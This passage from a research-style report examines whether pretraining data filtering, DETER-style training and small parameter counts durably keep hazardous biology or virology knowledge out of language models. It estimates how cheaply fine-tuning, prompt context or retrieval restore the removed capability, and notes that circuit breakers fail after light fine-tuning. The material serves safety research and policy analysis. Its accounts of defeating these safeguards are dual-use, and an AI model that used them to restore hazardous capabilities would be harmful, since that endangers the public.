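| 3 billion | 29 | 786–1,311 | 0.25–0.42 | 47–79 |

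The ranges arise because the team tested the models only at intervals. For the largest model, the upper end is 24 × 10^18 operations. An H100, a common AI processor, can do 989 × 10^12 operations a second at its peak, and the team assumed 34 per cent of that, so the time is

$$\frac{24\times10^{18}}{0.34\times989\times10^{12}}\approx 71{,}000\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 20 hours, at 4 dollars an hour. At the same rates, the original training of this model would cost about 19,000 dollars. Mutation prediction came back for less, at roughly 16 to 24 dollars.

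Restoring the 650-million-parameter models' ability to model viral proteins raised their perplexity on non-viral proteins by less than 3 per cent. That loss would do little to deter someone who wanted the viral ability.

A laboratory could also restore part of the ability by accident. When the team fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins, its score for viral mutations rose by 63 per cent of the original gap between it and the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved when fine-tuned on the same data, and it stayed ahead.

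Better models might need more retraining to regain the filtered-out domain. The team used Meta's ESM-2 design, which is relatively weak on viral proteins, and trained for less than a third as many steps as Meta did. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when training stopped. Each model also comes from a single training run, and the tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

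### A language model without hazardous biology

The best-known language-model experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They filtered whole documents, flagging any that contained at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. In some versions, a small classifier then decided which flagged documents to remove. The strictest version used the list alone and removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training.

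A model can score 46 per cent on the biology questions in WMDP, the exam on hazardous knowledge, by always picking the longest answer. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second version of the exam, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about the level of guessing on this version, and their general abilities were largely intact.

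To test durability, the team fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers. The exam's questions came from papers of this kind, so the test favoured the attacker. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study, reports that the filtered models improved but still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. Circuit breakers stopped working after a little of this training. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text disabled them, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

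Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50 and that reversing the filter costs under $100. The first estimate looks right. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the run takes about 1.3 × 10^19 operations, or roughly ten hours on one H100. But the filtered models had not fully caught up after 305 million tokens, so the experiment does not establish the second estimate, and the full cost of recovery is unknown.

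The early publicity, by contrast, overstated the filtered model's resistance to further training. The University of Oxford's announcement quoted Stephen Casper, who co-led the study, as saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But its scores did rise with further training, and 50 dollars pays for very little training.

Filtering also did not stop the model from using information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summaries, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, but combining the summaries with fine-tuning defeated every defence the team tried. Connecting a filtered model to a search engine could therefore undo most of the benefit.

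### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter must keep or discard each text whole. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found this wasteful when they tried to remove medicine, their harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Only about 23 per cent of the documents in their corpus contained no medical tokens, so a document filter lets a lot of medicine through. It also discards much useful text, because only half of the tokens in the documents it flagged were medical.

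Researchers trained a small classifier to mark individual tokens as medical, then tested two ways of handling them. With loss masking, the model still reads the marked tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. With removal, it sees a placeholder instead.

The largest model in the study had 1.8 billion weights. When trained with token removal, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about a thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss outside biology and medicine. Filtering has to start early, though, because the effect was about ten times smaller when Rathi and Radford left the first 40 per cent of training unfiltered.

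They also fine-tuned each model on biomedical papers until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, reaching that level took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after unlearning with RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 13 times as many after removal, the most precise filter. Document filtering's advantage over a post-training method was much smaller here than in O'Brien and colleagues' study, perhaps partly because the two teams measured recovery differently.

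### Training against the domain

Filtering leaves a model ignorant of a subject but free to learn it later. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, a November study from the Swiss university EPFL, tried to make later learning harder as well. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then used the most medical quarter of what they had removed as negative examples. In simplified form, ordinary training changes the weights $\theta$ by

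$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{kept}}(\theta)$$

which reduces the prediction error on the kept text. After every 50 such steps, DETER adds one in the opposite direction for medical text:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $c$ sets the strength of each push (5 in most runs). Simple unlearning methods apply the same push to a finished model, which often damages its other abilities. In DETER, ordinary training continues after each push and can repair much of the damage.

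The table shows how many million tokens of biomedical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model's error on such papers. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models they had already trained on filtered data, so the RMU figures aren't comparable with Rathi and Radford's.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
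| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER multiplied the retraining needed by about 20, with almost no cost in general ability, though the model did get worse at biology. But 20 times a tiny amount is still tiny. The team trained on about 20 tokens per weight, or 20.6 billion in all, so the share needed for recovery is

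$$\frac{2.09\times10^{6}}{20.6\times10^{9}}\approx 0.01\%$$

At the protein study's prices, that much fine-tuning takes about 40 seconds and costs four cents.

Four cents of training probably wouldn't teach a model much medicine, however. The models trained with plain filtering needed only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, to match the unfiltered model's error on research papers. The filter had removed some four billion tokens, so they can't have learned the missing subject from so little. The unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, so a filtered model could probably match it largely by picking up how research papers are written. Medical questions are a better test, and on those the DETER model still did worse than the filtered one after about 16 million tokens. Even so, a small budget was enough to defeat every method on the measure the team chose.

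### Do larger models resist better?

These studies' findings differ on how model size affects recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less retraining to recover, as a share of their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found that this share grew with model size. Roland and colleagues' larger models also resisted retraining better, but the amount of retraining text was fixed, so it became relatively smaller as the models grew.

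Much of the disagreement may come from how long each team trained its models. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens, so the share rises whenever a larger model needs more tokens to recover. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so the share falls if the tokens needed for recovery grow more slowly than the model. In Glarou and Jaggi's results, the tokens needed to undo DETER rose more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, but the original training grew ninefold, so the share fell from about 0.017 to 0.010 per cent. For plain filtering, it fell from about 0.006 to 0.0005 per cent.

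The tests also measure different things. The unfiltered protein models had trained on viral proteins, so a filtered model had to learn what it had missed. The gap between them widened with model size, and although larger models learned more from each step, they didn't learn fast enough to offset the wider gap. In the medical studies, much of the recovery may have been a change of style, which a larger model can probably pick up quickly.

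The protein trend is also less certain for the largest model. The team measured this at only four points during that model's fine-tuning. The range for the number of tokens it needed, 786 to 1,311 million, includes the whole range for the model with 650 million weights, so it might have needed fewer tokens than the smaller model. It still required more computation in total, because it uses about four times as much to process each token.

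The answer could change the cost of recovery for a frontier model by a factor of several hundred. Suppose a developer filters the data for a model trained with 10^25 operations. If recovery takes 0.3 per cent of that computing, as in the larger protein models, it would cost about 100,000 dollars at the same prices. At 0.01 per cent, as with DETER, it would cost about 3,300 dollars, and at 0.0005 per cent, less than 200 dollars. The largest protein model used less than a thousandth of 10^25 operations, so these figures mainly show how little anyone knows about filtering at that scale.

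### The right data and the right skill

The usual reply is that computing is cheap compared with data. In the conference version of their paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 can run thousands more. They expect good data to be the bottleneck. They think a useful collection of hazardous text might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. The WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000 to make. EleutherAI likewise hopes only that filtering will be enough to stop people who are short of data.

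This reply is weak for medicine. It's also weak for viral proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases, which is why Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of collecting them out of their estimate. The reply is much stronger for subjects that depend on unpublished laboratory know-how, but filtering contributes less there, because text that was never public was probably not in the training corpus either.

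Data controls could help where governments or publishers can still restrict the material. In the protein study, filtering out some viral families had little effect on the others, so the models weren't simply inferring the missing viruses from related ones. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging for proposals to control access to the most sensitive sequences.

Lack of skill is becoming a weaker barrier to fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues note that some people may not yet know how to fine-tune a language model. But O'Brien (2026), who already knew how to code, describes in a LessWrong post getting "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. O'Brien considers filtering alone insufficient for models with public weights and worries that *Deep Ignorance* painted "a too rosy picture". O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but not to hold as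 models improve. An expert's experience doesn't prove that a beginner could do the same, but it suggests that the skill barrier is an unreliable safeguard for a model that will stay public for years.

### One missing subject or nearly everything

All these experiments restore one subject to an otherwise general model, whereas a narrow system lacks most subjects. The discussion under O'Brien's post quotes the British MP Sarah Edwards, who asked in an October 2026 hearing with the AI Security Institute why models need to learn from everything. She suggested that models for very specific public-sector tasks would be easier to contain. If a developer trained a model that way, the amount of training needed to restore viral proteins to a general protein model would be a poor guide to the amount needed to make the narrow model general.

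Recovering one subject takes little training partly because there is little to teach. Viral proteins made up 0.9 per cent of the full collection, so the unfiltered model saw roughly 2.8 billion tokens of them, assuming they are about as long as other proteins. The largest filtered model needed 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens to recover, or 28 to 47 per cent as many. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia models, restoring biology took about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training used.

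If restoring each missing subject cost a quarter to two-thirds of its original training, restoring nearly all of them would cost the same fraction of a full training run. For the largest protein model, that would be roughly $5,000 to $13,000 instead of $79.

This estimate is crude and could be too high or too low. Subjects overlap, so the twentieth would probably take less training to teach than the first. But the filtered models had already learned what viral proteins share with other proteins, or what medicine shares with other writing, while a model trained only on discharge notes might lack much of the reasoning that makes a new subject easy to learn. Teaching the missing subjects need never take more training than building a new general model of the same size, since anyone can discard the old weights and start again.

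A specialist model made from a general one could need far less training to become general again, since NVIDIA's half-size headline classifier regained some general knowledge from financial headlines alone. The right benchmark would be a network trained only on the narrow data, but none of these teams trained one and then tried to make it general.

### Using another open model

Nobody would spend thousands of dollars turning a headline classifier into a general assistant when they could download a better assistant of the same size for free. O'Brien and colleagues cite 2024 estimates that open models trail closed ones by only 6 to 12 months. A high restoration cost would be good evidence about what the classifier lacks, but it would do almost nothing to stop people from getting general AI.

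Filtering out dangerous subjects is also less effective when people can use another model instead. Leaving viruses out of one protein model achieves little if another public model handles them better, and ESM-2 does worse on viral proteins than other protein language models. Filtering protects most when the filtered model is clearly better than every unfiltered model people can download, but that is also when someone has the most reason to restore what was removed.

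The hospital with a note-summarising model, by contrast, cares what its own system can do on its own network. A criminal who wants malware can get help from another model, but that model wouldn't have the hospital's patient records or passwords. If the hospital controls the weights and allows no fine-tuning, how easily someone could retrain the summariser matters less than whether it can pick up a missing skill from the documents and tools it can access.

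## Small models and what a parameter count limits

The hospital could also buy a model so small that it has little room for anything beyond its job. Most of the limits examined so far depend on the values of the model's weights, which further training can change. Retraining does not change the number of weights, or parameter count, unless someone adds new ones. The parameter count caps how many facts a model can store, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do.

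### How much a weight can hold

Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, so a model with a billion weights takes up two gigabytes and can't hold more information than that. Training fills only part of this space. Two measurements put the usable storage at about 2 and 3.6 bits per weight, which for a billion weights comes to

$$\frac{2\times10^9}{8}=250\text{ million bytes}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{3.6\times10^9}{8}=450\text{ million bytes}$$

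or 250 to 450 megabytes.

The lower figure comes from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained models on invented biographies. They picked each person's birthday, employer and other details at random, so they knew how many bits each fact contained and could work out from a model's predictions how many of those bits it had learned. Models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

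For the higher figure, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. A string of $n$ tokens drawn from a vocabulary of $V$ contains $n\log_2V$ bits. If a trained model gives the string probability $p$, it has memorised

$$n\log_2V+\log_2p$$

bits of it. A model that has learned nothing gives every string the same probability and scores 0, while one that predicts the string with certainty scores the full $n\log_2V$. The team kept enlarging the dataset until the total stopped rising. One model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at 25.1 million bits, or about 3.7 per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra precision went unused.

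Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only 0.785 bits per weight, or about 100 megabytes for a billion weights. They trained small models on thousands of short sums, each with a randomly chosen answer, and counted only the bits in the answers, whereas Morris and colleagues counted every token in a string. This difference probably explains much of the gap, because telling thousands of very similar sums apart uses up weights but adds nothing to Song and Ye's count. Training time may also have contributed. The small number of layers probably didn't, because Song and Ye's models had two layers and Morris and colleagues' two-layer models stored between 3.6 and 3.9 bits per weight.

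All three figures measure what ordinary training achieved in fairly small models, so they estimate a practical ceiling, and the only strict ceiling is the size of the file.

Even 250 megabytes, or two billion bits, can hold many facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that storing an institution's founding year takes about 9 bits if the model already knows that the year lies between 1500 and 2025. Two billion bits would hold about 220 million such years, ignoring the space needed to link each one to a name. The half a million tokens of virology that Roland and colleagues used to retrain their models amount to roughly two megabytes of plain text. So a model with a billion weights has room for almost any single dangerous subject. Its size limits how much it can store but doesn't determine which facts it stores.

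### Facts do not compress

Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tested how many obscure facts models of different sizes know. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, covering facts such as the year a minor university opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li set the levels using reference models of increasing size, so that the reference model for a level can typically answer its questions and the next smaller one can't. The final results use the 1,311 questions left after ambiguous ones were removed.

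Across 93 open models, the score rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted the score much better than the number active for each token. A model like DeepSeek-R1 therefore seems to store its facts across all its experts, including the many that are inactive for any given token.

Li then asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. For 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li fitted

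$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log_{10}N+\beta_2t$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $t$ is the release date in months. The gain per month at a fixed size, $\beta_2$, was 0.13 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If models had become as much more efficient at storing facts as they have at passing reasoning tests, it would have been about 1.3 points, or 15 points a year.

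The data don't rule out slow progress. At the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval, the gain would be 0.33 points a month. Since doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 points, the size needed for a given score would then halve about every 14 months.

Benjamin and Lawrence found serious faults in an earlier version of the study when they re-ran its analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. They flagged 131 of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, and found that the code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper. When they corrected both problems, Li's estimate of the size of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed, fell from 9.7 trillion weights to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and Li later revised the scoring and the questions. But Benjamin and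 Lawrence still found no progress over time in every check they tried, including controlling for the developer and model family and removing the open reference models. The trend is therefore much more trustworthy than the size estimates for closed models.

The flat trend doesn't prove that today's models can't store more facts, though. Li's explanation is that better training packs skills into fewer weights. That should leave more room for facts, yet the fact scores did not rise. Developers may be using that room for other things, since obscure facts, such as when a minor bridge opened, have little commercial value. A small model trained specifically on facts about one subject might do much better than these general models.

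### Skills need fewer weights every year

Reasoning tests give a very different picture. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

$$\rho=\frac{\hat N}{N}$$

where $N$ is its actual number of weights and $\hat N$ is the number that a reference model would need to score as well. If a model with 2 billion weights matches a 6-billion-weight reference model, its density is 3. The team estimated the density of 29 open models from five tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming. The highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 gives 3.5 months. Over a year, that compounds to

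$$2^{12/3.5}\approx10.8$$

so the number of weights needed for a given score falls about elevenfold. Suppose a regulator caps some class of models at one billion weights because a worrying skill currently needs ten billion. At this rate, the skill would fit under the cap in just under a year, and the regulator would have to cut the cap about elevenfold every year to keep up.

Other data show a similar pace. In *Small models, big threats*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) found that across more than 5,000 open models, the size needed to average 35 per cent on six tests fell about tenfold in a year. Using developers' published results, Li found that models of a fixed size gained about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a hard science exam, and 0.6 on MMLU, but only 0.03 on SimpleQA, a test of isolated facts. The small gain on SimpleQA fits the finding that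 facts do not compress.

The exact rate deserves some doubt. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the choice of tests and reference models, and they estimated how prediction error falls with size by training reference models of at most 0.8 billion weights. They also have a stake in small models. One of their main examples is MiniCPM, which matched Mistral 7B, released four months earlier, with 35 per cent of the weights, and Tsinghua University lists the MiniCPM series among the team's own releases. Benjamin and Lawrence call the original paper "very suspect" but give no reasons.

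The trend also cannot continue indefinitely. Four years of doubling every 3.5 months would shrink a 70-billion-weight model about 13,000-fold, to some 5 million weights. At 3.6 bits each, those weights could store little more than two megabytes, far too little for the facts MMLU tests.

### Smaller models, longer training

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, challenge the idea that all abilities improve in this way. They used the same six tests as Puri but compared models by the computing used in their original training instead of by size. For each test, they fitted a curve meant to lie above 98 per cent of the models from one period, then checked it against models from the next. The curve held up well on four of the tests (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and two reasoning tests), where at most about 4 per cent of newer models scored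 above it. Scores in maths kept rising for the same amount of computing.

Both findings can be true because developers now train small models for much longer. Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, has 70 billion weights in its largest version and learned from 2 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, from 2025, has 4 billion weights and learned from about 36 trillion. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, their training took

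$$6\times(70\times10^9)\times(2\times10^{12})\approx8.4\times10^{23}$$

$$6\times(4\times10^9)\times(36\times10^{12})\approx8.6\times10^{23}$$

operations. The two models used almost the same amount of computing and scored 69 and 73 per cent on MMLU, but the newer one has only about a seventeenth as many weights.

Much of the reduction in size therefore depends on longer training. Longer training costs more, but it doesn't make a cap on size effective, because the finished model is still small enough to meet it.

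### Answering with and without written reasoning

Size matters more when a model has to answer at once. The four tests that stayed stable in Zhang and colleagues' study are multiple-choice, and the standard software for them picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. In the maths test, the model writes out a solution first. On GPQA, scores without written working stayed stable for a given amount of computing, while developers' published scores, for which models are often allowed to reason at length, rose quickly for a given size. The first comparison holds computing fixed and the second holds size fixed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

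One plausible reason that written reasoning helps small models is that each token gives the model another pass through its layers, and the text serves as notes. A model that answers at once has to do all its work in one pass. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, so a model with a billion weights does about as much arithmetic writing 1,000 tokens as a trillion-weight model does writing one.

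Some abilities that involve no written reasoning do seem to grow with size. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) reports how many associations from a prompt a model can recall, and fits the result to

$$K_{50}=c\,N^{0.82}$$

Doubling the number of weights multiplies this capacity by about 1.8. The fit uses only 11 models from four families, and the exponent could be between 0.67 and 1.25. Still, this capacity matters to the hospital because a discharge summary may contain a dozen drugs, each with its own dose and schedule, and a model that is too small may mix them up.

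Very small models can be extremely good at a narrow range of problems when they can reason at length before answering. VibeThinker-1.5B, which the Chinese company Weibo released in November 2025, scored 80.3 per cent on the AIME 2024 maths competition, against 79.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, which has over 400 times as many parameters. On the science questions in GPQA, which require more knowledge, VibeThinker scored 46.7 per cent against R1's 71.5.

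Smaller models are gaining general ability too. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that a 17-gigabyte compressed version of Gemma 4 31B scores 39 on an index of ability, while the older, 63-gigabyte gpt-oss-120B scores 33.

Small models can also do harm. Puri cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion weights were more politically persuasive than a human control group. Puri also modelled disinformation, phishing and voice-cloning campaigns on real cases, and estimated that ten older data-centre processors, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide enough computing for any of them. The estimate assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion weights can do the work well enough, which Puri admits nobody has fully proved.

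### Borrowing what the weights lack

Longer reasoning does little to make up for missing facts. Li compared 30 models with and without it and found an average gain of 2.3 percentage points on obscure facts, and none on the most obscure ones. Reasoning may help a model recall a fact it has stored, but it can't produce one the model never learned, such as a founding year.

Retrieval can give a small model access to knowledge that its weights don't store. In 2022, DeepMind's RETRO, which has 7.5 billion weights and searches a database of two trillion tokens, predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which has more than twenty times as many weights. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions on biology absent from their training data once the prompt contained a summary. A storage limit of 250 megabytes therefore does little to restrict the information available to a model that can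 read a hospital's whole document archive.

Tools extend a model's skills in the same way. A model that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator, and one with internet access can send a hard question to a much larger model and pass on the reply. The small model's parameter count then describes only one part of the system.

### Small and general, larger and narrow

Alibaba trained small general models in the same family as Qwen3-32B, so comparing them with the headline classifier that NVIDIA's team cut from Qwen3-32B cleanly separates size from narrowness. The table compares them. The GPT-3 score comes from *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026).

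| Model | Weights (billions) | MMLU (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline classifier | about 5 | 25.5 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, before chat training | 4 | 73.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, before chat training | 0.6 | 52.8 | 24.7 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 | 43.9 | – |

After the usual correction for guessing, Qwen3-4B scores about 64 per cent on MMLU, while the slightly larger classifier scores about 1 per cent. Even Qwen3-0.6B, with roughly a ninth of the classifier's weights, scores 37 per cent. The classifier's low score therefore comes from pruning and from retraining only on headlines, not from its size. Xiao and colleagues also found that pruned and distilled models usually have a lower density than the models they came from, so a pruned model's performance is a poor measure of what a model with that many weights could do.

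Limited capacity can even push a model towards general skills. Morris and colleagues note that a recent model with 8 billion weights learned from about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of that amount. In their experiments with real text, models memorised passages until they ran out of capacity, then began to replace those memories with patterns that apply to many texts.

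Song and Ye saw something similar in division with remainders, where the answers follow a rule. For one version of the task, the training set had 6,328 problems, and their answers contained about 43,000 bits. At 0.785 bits per weight, a model would need about 55,000 weights to memorise them. Models slightly smaller than that got nearly all the problems right, including those not in the training set, so they must have learned something more compact than a list of answers. A small model trained on broad data tends to learn whatever is most widely useful, so a developer who wants a narrow model has to control what it learns.

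### One billion parameters in European law

EU lawmakers nevertheless used size as a sign of generality. The AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines by their "significant generality" and ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes the number of parameters as one way to judge generality. A model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, which for a language model means predicting text. The recital does not treat every smaller model as narrow.

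Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model is now presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose this figure as roughly the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that amount is about 17 trillion tokens.

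The two proxies can give conflicting results. Llama 2's smallest version has 7 billion weights, well above the recital's figure, but its training took only about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, which is below the guidelines' compute threshold. Qwen3-0.6B has fewer than a billion weights but exceeds the compute threshold, at about 1.3 × 10^23 operations. Compute is the better proxy because it reflects the long training that makes modern small models capable. But broad and narrow training can use the same amount of compute, so the guidelines allow exceptions both ways. For example, a large model that only transcribes speech can fall outside the definition.

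The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the Sanders and Casar bill. Puri argues that such thresholds miss small models and that lowering them wouldn't work. In Puri's comparison, ordinary business and scientific workloads, such as training a recommendation system, needed more computing than the harmful campaigns did.

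Under another threshold set by the Commission, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less. Lee and colleagues' strongest version of UNDO would probably exceed the threshold, since it took 60 to 80 per cent as much computing as retraining.

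The headline classifier would look general by either parameter count or training compute. It has about five billion parameters, and training its parent model took about 7 × 10^24 operations, if those count towards its total. To show that it is narrow, its developer would have to rely on the exception and provide evidence of what it can't do. The guidelines give examples of narrow models but no test for narrowness.
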